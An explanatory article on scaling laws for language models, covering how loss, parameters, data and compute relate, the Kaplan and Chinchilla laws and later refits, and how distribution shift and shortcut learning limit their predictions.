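# Scaling laws for language models and their limits under distribution shift

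## What scaling laws measure and what changes when the test data differ

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Scaling laws are fitted equations that use the model's size, the amount of text it trains on, and the amount of computation used in training to predict how good those probabilities will be. Developers rely on them because a large training run costs too much to repeat, so they have to make the main decisions before it starts.

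A scaling law predicts a model's average error on text from the same source as its training text. Most people want to use models on other text, such as a customer's emails or a question nobody has asked before. Researchers disagree about how far the prediction carries over to such cases.

### Loss

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss, is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to those actual tokens, so a lower loss means better predictions.

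Suppose a model's input is "She put the" and the text continues "kettle on the stove". The calculation below uses invented but plausible probabilities.

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| on | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| stove | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The four values add up to about 4.6, so the average loss is 1.15 nats per token. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts the loss to 1.66 bits. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 3.2, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. The loss rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to the token that actually appears. If it had given "kettle" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the average loss would have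 been 1.73.

A model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of V tokens has a loss of ln V, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses as a baseline. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this is about 10.8. No model can reach zero loss on real text, because the context doesn't always determine the next word. For example, several words could reasonably follow "She put the". The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, which is the uncertainty that remains even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) sets this out formally. Some scaling laws include an estimate of this minimum, called the irreducible loss and written E.

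The largest developers still use loss as a working measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using it to compare models across companies. The post gave OpenAI's own values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 since then, as overfeed.news reported in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the test text behind these values is OpenAI's internal source code. A loss of 0.9 on code would not be equivalent to a loss of 0.9 on novels, because the lowest achievable loss differs between the two kinds of text. Loss also depends on how the text is split into tokens.

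### Parameters, tokens, compute and the power law

In scaling laws, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

Training compute C depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, so the total is about 6N per token, which gives the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had four times as many parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and took about 5.0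 × 10²³. Similar amounts of compute can therefore produce very different models, and much of the work on scaling laws concerns how to divide C between N and D.

The relationship between loss and each of these quantities is close to a power law. In its simplest form, for model size alone,

$$L = kN^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss and k and α are constants that researchers fit to measured results. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

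$$\log L = \log k - \alpha \log N$$

which is the equation of a straight line. On log-log axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, the losses of small and large models fall along a line with slope −α, and a forecast for a bigger model consists of extending the line. If the equation includes a floor E, the line bends and flattens as it nears the floor, and only the excess L − E stays straight.

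Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss falls with model size, using models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The exponent α for model size N was about 0.076, so doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. Halving the loss through size alone would take a model about nine thousand times larger. Each doubling reduces the loss only slightly, but the reductions are very regular, which makes the laws useful for planning.

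### The same-source assumption

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least a few upvotes. They set aside 660 million of its roughly 22.9 billion tokens for testing. The models were not trained on the test pages, but those pages came from the same collection and had passed the same filter as the training pages.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted their scaling law to the training loss in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla. They reasoned that the models never got through the whole corpus, so each new batch of training text was in effect a fresh test. Using the training loss in place of the test loss looks sound. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the smoothed training loss matched the loss on held-out text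 about as closely as sampling error allows. But the match depends on both texts coming from the same source. If the text a user cares about came from somewhere else, the training loss would no longer be an unbiased estimate of the loss on that text.

Every standard scaling law rests on this assumption. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) state in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* that a scaling law therefore applies only to the training distribution used to fit it. A "distribution" here is the full set of texts a source could produce, together with how often it produces each.

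### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it meets in testing or use. A test on data from the training source is in-distribution, and a test on data from a different source is out-of-distribution. It helps to split the data into inputs *x* and correct answers *y*, and to write their joint distribution as

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

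The first factor describes which inputs appear and how often, and the second is the rule that links an input to its answer. A shift can change either factor or both.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. For example, a classifier trained to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews in Standard American English might be tested on reviews in African-American English. Some of the vocabulary and grammar would be new to it, but the same opinions would still count as favourable or unfavourable.

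A subpopulation shift changes only the proportions of the groups in the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts that arise in practice, includes a set of 448,000 online comments. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups are comments that mention particular demographic identities. All the groups occur in training, some of them rarely. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of comments that mention no identity and on 70% of those that do. If comments that mention an identity make up a tenth of the test set, overall accuracy is 92.5%. If they make up half, the same classifier's accuracy is 82.5%. For this reason, Koh and colleagues usually score a model by its performance on its worst group.

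A concept shift changes which output is correct for a given input. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of research on natural-language processing, gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. With language models, the prompt itself can make this change. One test item in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) redefines π as 462 and then asks for its first digit. The right answer is 4, but nearly everything in the training text suggests 3.

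Covariate shift and concept shift are not always easy to tell apart. If the redefinition counts as part of the input, one could say that the rule ("use the definitions you are given") never changed and that the prompt is merely an unusual input. Similarly, the survey notes that adding a label such as "mascara review" to the text turns a concept shift into a covariate shift. In plain next-token prediction, where *x* is the preceding text and *y* the next token, moving to a new kind of text usually changes both factors together.

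Still, the distinction matters because more training data can make predictions worse when the rule linking inputs to answers changes. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) derives this effect exactly for a simple linear model in which every feature has a weaker effect on the answer at test time than in training. More training data improves the predictions when the effects keep more than half their original strength, but below half it makes them worse, and a model that had learned nothing would do better. Language models are far more complicated, so the threshold of one half does not transfer to them, but the result shows that more data can hurt even a well-tuned model with no other defect.

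### Shortcuts

A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a surface pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data or the prompt but not after a distribution shift. The best-known case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system must decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label).

To build large datasets for this task, researchers paid crowd workers to read premises and write one hypothesis of each type. Workers in a hurry found it easiest to contradict a premise by negating something. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, the contradicting hypothesis was that she is *not* taking money for them. Words like "nobody" and "never" therefore became strong signs of contradiction. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports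 that only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples in one such dataset, MultiNLI, pair a negation word with the entailment label. A classifier can use negation words to predict contradiction without comparing the two sentences.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, and 300 of the hypotheses contain "not". The classifier labels all 300 as contradictions and gets 80% of the other 700 right.

| | Pairs with "not" answered correctly | Other pairs answered correctly | Accuracy |
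|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training: 270 of the 300 are contradictions | 270 | 560 | 83% |
| New source: 100 of the 300 are contradictions | 100 | 560 | 66% |

In the new source, "not" is equally common under all three labels, so it no longer helps predict the label, and the classifier's score falls by 17 points. The score of 83% did not reveal this weakness because the held-out pairs came from the old source and contain the same cue.

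Measurements on real systems support this. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of the test pairs correctly in the dataset SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would score 34%. The best of three strong systems that also used the premises scored 86.5% on the full test set but 72.7% on the pairs the simple classifier had got wrong. That drop probably overstates the damage somewhat, because the harder subset leaves out every pair on which the cues led to the correct label. A later review by Du, He and colleagues (2022), *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, cites a loss of more than 20% in accuracy for BERT-base, a widely used model of about 2018, when the test data came from outside the training distribution.

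### Four views of what scale does under a shift

All of these systems were small by current standards, and the shortcut explanation leaves open whether scaling up reduces the problem or makes it worse. The worrying possibility is inverse scaling, in which performance on a task gets worse as models get larger or train with more compute.

There are four competing views of how scale affects performance when the test data differ from the training data. The first is that gains carry over. Kaplan and colleagues found that as their models grew, loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with loss on WebText2, staying higher by a roughly constant amount. The second is that the training text determines which gaps close, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues stress including the kinds of text one cares about. The third is that larger models can rely more on shortcuts and memorised patterns. Much of the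 evidence for this comes from McKenzie and colleagues, who found eleven tasks with inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models grow. The fourth is that such failures fade with scale. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) supports this view with results on six of those eleven tasks, where performance fell with size at first and then rose again in the largest models.

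## The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Most scaling laws in use today derive from two studies, one published in 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, and the other in 2022 by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. Both groups found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow, but they disagreed about how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Kaplan's group recommended much larger models, while Hoffmann's recommended smaller models trained on more text. Later work has supported the 2022 findings and has traced most of the disagreement to how the earlier experiments counted parameters and set up training.

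### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers left this table out of the parameter count N because models of different depths then fell on a single line. For a given N, the shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

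They then fitted a separate law for each factor that can hold a model back.

| Limiting factor | How they measured it | Fitted law | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size N | Models of many sizes, trained almost until the loss stopped falling | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss × 0.84 |
| Data D | One large model trained on subsets of the text, stopped when the test loss no longer fell | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss × 0.80 |
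| Compute C | The best model size at each budget | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Loss × 0.89 |

In the last row, C is in petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each law applies only when the other factors are plentiful. (For cases where size and data both run short, Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws into one equation, which also describes overfitting.)

The size law predicts a loss of about 2.3 nats for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1 nat for one with 88 trillion. The second figure should not be taken literally, because these equations have no term for irreducible loss, E. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in the range they tested, but they noted that the loss must eventually level off because text has some entropy.

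Their advice on spending compute came from a further equation for the course of training:

$$L(N,S) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.077} + \left(\frac{S_c}{S}\right)^{0.76}$$

Here S is the number of training steps, and N_c and S_c are fitted constants. The second term shrinks quickly as training goes on, while the first shrinks slowly as the model grows. A large model stopped early can therefore reach a lower loss than a small model trained to the end. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that stopping is most efficient when the loss is still about 10% above its final value. Compared with training a smaller model to within 2% of its final loss, this reaches the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters and 65% less compute.

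Kaplan et al. wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." In their fit, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

Kaplan et al. also noticed that their laws contradict each other if extended far enough. If data grows as slowly as they recommended, the loss can fall only as C^−0.03 under the data law, but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.05. The two predictions cross at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, so at least one law must fail by that point. They estimated that these figures could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. The crossing point looked remote in 2020, but Gopher's training soon used more than half that much compute.

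Developers meanwhile built models broadly in line with Kaplan's advice to favor model size over training data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on about half a token per parameter.

### Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates

Hoffmann and colleagues studied the same question with larger models, training more than 400 with about 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They also set the learning rate differently. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, because a schedule more than 25% longer than the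 run clearly raised the final loss.

They estimated the best allocation in three ways.

In its training-curve method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trains each of a fixed set of model sizes for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, and records the loss throughout. For each of 1,500 compute values, it finds the run with the lowest loss and notes the model's size and the number of tokens it had seen. Power laws fitted to these runs give the best model size and amount of data for any compute budget.

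The equal-compute method fixes the compute budget and varies model size. Hoffmann et al. chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller models more tokens so that every run used the same amount of compute. As model size increases, the final loss falls and then rises, because the smallest models are too small for the budget and the largest get too little training. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, took its lowest point, and fitted a power law through the nine lowest points.

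The equation method fits one formula to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

People usually use "the Chinchilla law" to mean the equation L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, which predicts the loss L from a model's parameter count N and the amount of training text D, in tokens. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the five constants by minimising the Huber loss, which limits the influence of outliers, between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. It reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

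| Estimate | Best size grows as | Best data grows as | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 67 billion |
| Equal compute | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 63 billion |
| Equation | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 40 billion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | – |

All three estimates imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. By these estimates, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was at least four times too large for the compute used to train it.

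Chinchilla was trained with roughly the same compute as Gopher to test that claim. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection of about twenty kinds of text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

This was strong evidence, though the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have had some of the test passages in its training data.

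A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of dividing compute between model size and training data. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, Kaplan and colleagues' fit recommends 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve method recommends 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model close to each size with the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The two recommendations differ by a factor of 1.6 at that budget, but the gap widens with compute because their exponents differ. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget, which is 588 times larger, they become about 490 billion and 69 billion parameters, a factor of seven.

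### Deriving the compute-optimal split

The equation makes it possible to calculate the best split directly. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C/6N. Substituting this into the law leaves one unknown:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As N grows, the middle term falls and the last term rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, so one sets the derivative with respect to N to zero. Multiplying the result by N and writing D for C/6N gives

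$$\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B D^{-\beta}$$

At the optimum, then, a 1% increase in model size would reduce the loss by the same amount as a 1% increase in data. If one of them helped more, it would pay to shift compute towards it. Solving for N and D gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

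The irreducible loss E does not affect the best allocation, and the growth rates depend only on α and β. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter relies on α and β being nearly equal.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Partway through a long learning-rate schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than that of a run planned to end at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training runs look less useful than they are, and helped lead Kaplan and colleagues to the wrong exponent. Two later studies found that other factors were the main causes of the error.

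In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) pointed to the embedding parameters that the 2020 study left out. These hardly matter in a large model but can outnumber all the other parameters in a small one. By Pearce and Song's fit to the Chinchilla models, embeddings make up half of the total when a model has about 10 million other parameters, and about 5% when it has a billion.

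Leaving out embedding parameters inflates the estimated exponent relating the best model size to compute. Suppose total compute grows 100-fold, and the best total model size and amount of data each grow tenfold, which gives an exponent of 0.5. Embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models, so the non-embedding part might grow thirtyfold over the same range. If only that part is counted, compute appears to grow 300-fold, and the exponent is log 30 / log 300, or about 0.60.

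To measure the effect, Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla equation was correct and used it to simulate training curves for 20 models covering the sizes in the 2020 study. Counting only non-embedding parameters, they got an exponent of 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 0.78 with a later set. They also trained five real models, all under 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

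Pearce and Song's analysis also explains why the two laws have different exponents for compute. Kaplan and colleagues' loss falls with an exponent of about 0.05, while the Chinchilla equation implies 0.16 to 0.18. The larger figures describe only the part of the loss above the floor, E. When Pearce and Song fitted a law without a floor to their simulated curves, the exponent dropped to just under 0.07. For the same reason, α = 0.34 and Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 aren't directly comparable.

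In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 set-up and then corrected it one step at a time, using over 900 training runs in all. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a large set of web pages. Each row except the last keeps the corrections from the rows above it.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best size at Chinchilla's compute |
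|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.835 | 3 trillion |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 292 billion |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 77 billion |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Like the embedding table, it makes up a large share of a small model's parameters. Leaving it out understated the parameter count by about 90% for the smallest models in the study and about 10% for the largest.

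Warmup is the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 set-up it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, more than some small models should train on in total. These models needed extra data to get through warmup, so the estimated optimal amount of data was too high at small compute budgets. This made the optimal amount of data appear to grow too slowly with compute, and the optimal model size too quickly.

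The optimizer settings caused trouble for a similar reason. Kaplan and colleagues processed about half a million tokens per training step at every size, which left small models with only a few hundred steps. They knew this and corrected for it mathematically, lowering their raw exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they tuned the optimizer but left the other two problems in place.

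Hoffmann and colleagues had favoured the learning-rate schedule as the explanation, but matching it to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03. The exponent in the final row was 0.497, without any decay.

Both studies found that the way parameters were counted was a major cause of the gap. Pearce and Song could account for nearly all of it this way, but in Porian and colleagues' experiments parameter counting explains less than half. Porian and colleagues' results are the better guide because their experiments used about a thousand times more compute and tested each cause separately. All of the errors they found were worst in the smallest models. Errors that shrink as models grow distort the fitted line, and extrapolation magnifies the distortion, so a flaw in models with a few million parameters could lead to a recommendation of 3 trillion parameters.

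### The refitted constants

Hoffmann and colleagues' equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but they trained Chinchilla on 20 per parameter, in line with their other two methods.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, worked out why. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs with very little data for their model size and fitted the same equation to the other 240. Their constants were E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

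The original constants had two faults. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. They also averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this.

The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the exponent for model size was oddly precise. They placed it between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated would take about 600,000 training runs. The refit gives an exponent of 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02, which agrees with the other two methods and implies roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

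The individual constants are still known much less precisely than they are printed. B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The irreducible loss E rose from 1.69 to 1.82 in the refit, or to 1.89 when Besiroglu and colleagues kept the five unusual runs. At budgets of 10²⁶ operations and above, the refit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts listed for Chinchilla's 50 model designs all differ from the counts the standard formula gives for their dimensions, by up to 15.2%. When they refitted the law with three different sets of counts, the constants and the 20-to-1 ratio stayed nearly the same.

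Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying them all by one number shifted the best ratio of tokens to parameters but left it just as constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count did more harm, because it made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Including or leaving out embeddings has a similar effect. They concluded that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. Their check supports the arithmetic, but it uses the same recovered runs as the refit, so it can't show whether the advice holds for other data or training methods.

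### Gopher and Chinchilla in numbers

With the refitted constants, one can compare the two DeepMind models term by term.

| | Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, 6ND | 5.88 × 10²³ | 5.04 × 10²³ |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.075 | 0.132 |
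| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 2.000 |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the predicted loss by 0.031 nats, but its smaller training set raises it by 0.057. Chinchilla's parameter and data terms are almost equal, as expected near the optimum when α and β are close. Under the formula, the optimum for Chinchilla's compute budget is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to the model DeepMind trained.

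Part of the 0.026 gap comes from Chinchilla's slightly larger compute budget. With the same compute, Gopher would be trained on 350 billion tokens, and its predicted loss would fall to 1.992. The remaining gap of about 0.018 comes from how compute is split between parameters and tokens.

Compute is a better measure of how much these seemingly tiny differences matter. According to the same equation, a model with the best allocation could reach Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute. Since Gopher was about four times too large, the equation also suggests that moderate errors in model size require little extra compute. Kaplan and colleagues had similarly found from their own equations that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute.

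### Training past the optimum

The compute-optimal split minimises only the compute used for training. Running a model also takes compute, and larger models need more of it each time they are used, so developers now often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports about 290 training tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 2 7B and nearly 900 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 1,900 for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

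The refitted equation predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 1,900 tokens per parameter. A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with 34 billion parameters and less than a fifth of the training compute, but it would need about four times as much compute to run. At roughly 2N operations per token, the smaller model makes up for its extra training compute after processing about 12 trillion tokens, which a widely used model could plausibly reach. The results are only rough, because the example has far more tokens per parameter than most of the runs used to fit the equation and ignores differences between Meta's data and DeepMind's.

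*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds that training past the Chinchilla optimum is the better use of compute when a system generates several answers to each question and one budget has to cover both training and those answers. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, built on the Chinchilla equation to adapt the laws to models trained this way. The equation remains a reference point even though many developers no longer aim for the optimum it describes.

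### What the constants depend on

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling studies, notes that researchers differ in the equation they fit, how they train their models and how they search for the best fit. Any of these choices can change the fitted numbers and the resulting estimate of the best number of tokens per parameter.

The training recipe affects small models more than large ones. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better optimizer settings each lowered the loss by up to half a nat at their smallest compute budgets, but by very little at their largest. A law fitted to poorly tuned runs will therefore have the wrong slope as well as the wrong height.

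The tokenizer matters because loss is measured per token and D is counted in tokens. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues said that their constants N_c and D_c have no fundamental meaning. If a tokenizer averages 4 bytes of text per token, 20 tokens per parameter equal 80 bytes per parameter, and a loss of 1.97 nats per token equals 0.71 bits per byte. At 3 bytes per token, the same values equal 60 bytes per parameter and 0.95 bits per byte. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring data in bytes and loss in bits per byte.

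The effect of the training corpus is harder to determine. The Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 for model size on OpenWebText2, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs had to repeat some of the text, which would mean that quality wasn't the cause.

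Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their equal-compute method on two other corpora. The exponent for model size was 0.50 on C4, a set of filtered web pages, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub, so the advice to grow models and data together held for both. Losses were above 2 nats on C4 but below 1 on the code. They measured each model's loss on the same kind of text it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model trained on web pages would predict code.

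## Overfitting, and why held-out loss does not reveal shortcuts

People often say that a model has overfitted when it does well in testing and badly in use, but this uses one word for two different failures. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training sample, such as the exact wording of a passage that appeared forty times, which don't recur in fresh text from the same source. The other failure is relying on a shortcut, a pattern that does recur in fresh text from that source and stops working only when the source changes.

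Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. It had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance. An overfitted network would have failed even on new pictures with the same layout.

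### Kaplan and colleagues' overfitting equation

When model size and data both run short, Kaplan and colleagues predict the loss from their combined equation:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Their fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. D here is the size of the dataset, which a model may train on more than once. The second term vanishes with unlimited data, leaving the law for model size, and the first vanishes with unlimited parameters, leaving the law for data.

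They defined overfitting as the percentage by which a model's loss exceeds what the same model would reach with unlimited data. Dividing one loss by the other gives

$$\frac{L(N,D)}{L(N,\infty)} = \left[1 + \left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The penalty therefore depends only on the ratio N^0.74/D. If a model is eight times larger, it needs 8^0.74, or about 4.7, times as much data to keep the penalty the same, which is where the rule of roughly five times the data comes from. The table applies the equation to sizes within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested.

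| Parameters | Tokens in dataset | Loss with unlimited data | Loss with this dataset | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4 billion | 2.76 | 2.82 | 2.2% |
| 800 million | 4 billion | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.9% |
| 800 million | 20 billion | 2.36 | 2.41 | 2.0% |

On 4 billion tokens, the larger model has a much bigger overfitting penalty than the smaller one, but its loss is still lower. Larger models can therefore overfit more in this sense and still do better on fresh text. Under the equation, loss never rises with model size.

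That is partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues trained their models. They stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling, and they used 10% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. They didn't retune the dropout for different sizes. The equation fitted well except on their smallest dataset, of about 20 million tokens. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) noted in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that some of the 2020 measurements do show loss rising when a model has too many parameters for its data, even with early stopping.

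The Chinchilla equation has no interaction of this kind. Its data term, B/D^β, is the same for every model size, so a shortage of data raises the loss by the same number of nats for a small model and a large one. This works well when a model sees each piece of text only once, but it becomes a problem when developers run short of text and start to repeat it.

### Laws for repeated data

One pass through a dataset is an epoch. If a dataset has U unique tokens and training lasts R epochs, the model processes D = UR tokens in total. Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models to find out what the repeats are worth, and replaced D in the Chinchilla equation with a smaller "effective" amount of data:

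$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/R^{*}}\right)$$

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimates R*, the constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses value, at about 15. Four epochs on the same text are then equivalent to one epoch on 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 epochs to one epoch on about 10.5 times as much. No amount of repetition is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion. The paper applies a similar discount to parameters beyond the number that the unique data would justify.

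Under this formula, extra epochs can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that too many epochs or parameters can raise the loss, but they left this out because they expected suitable regularization to prevent it. Regularization is any technique that discourages a model from fitting its training sample too closely.

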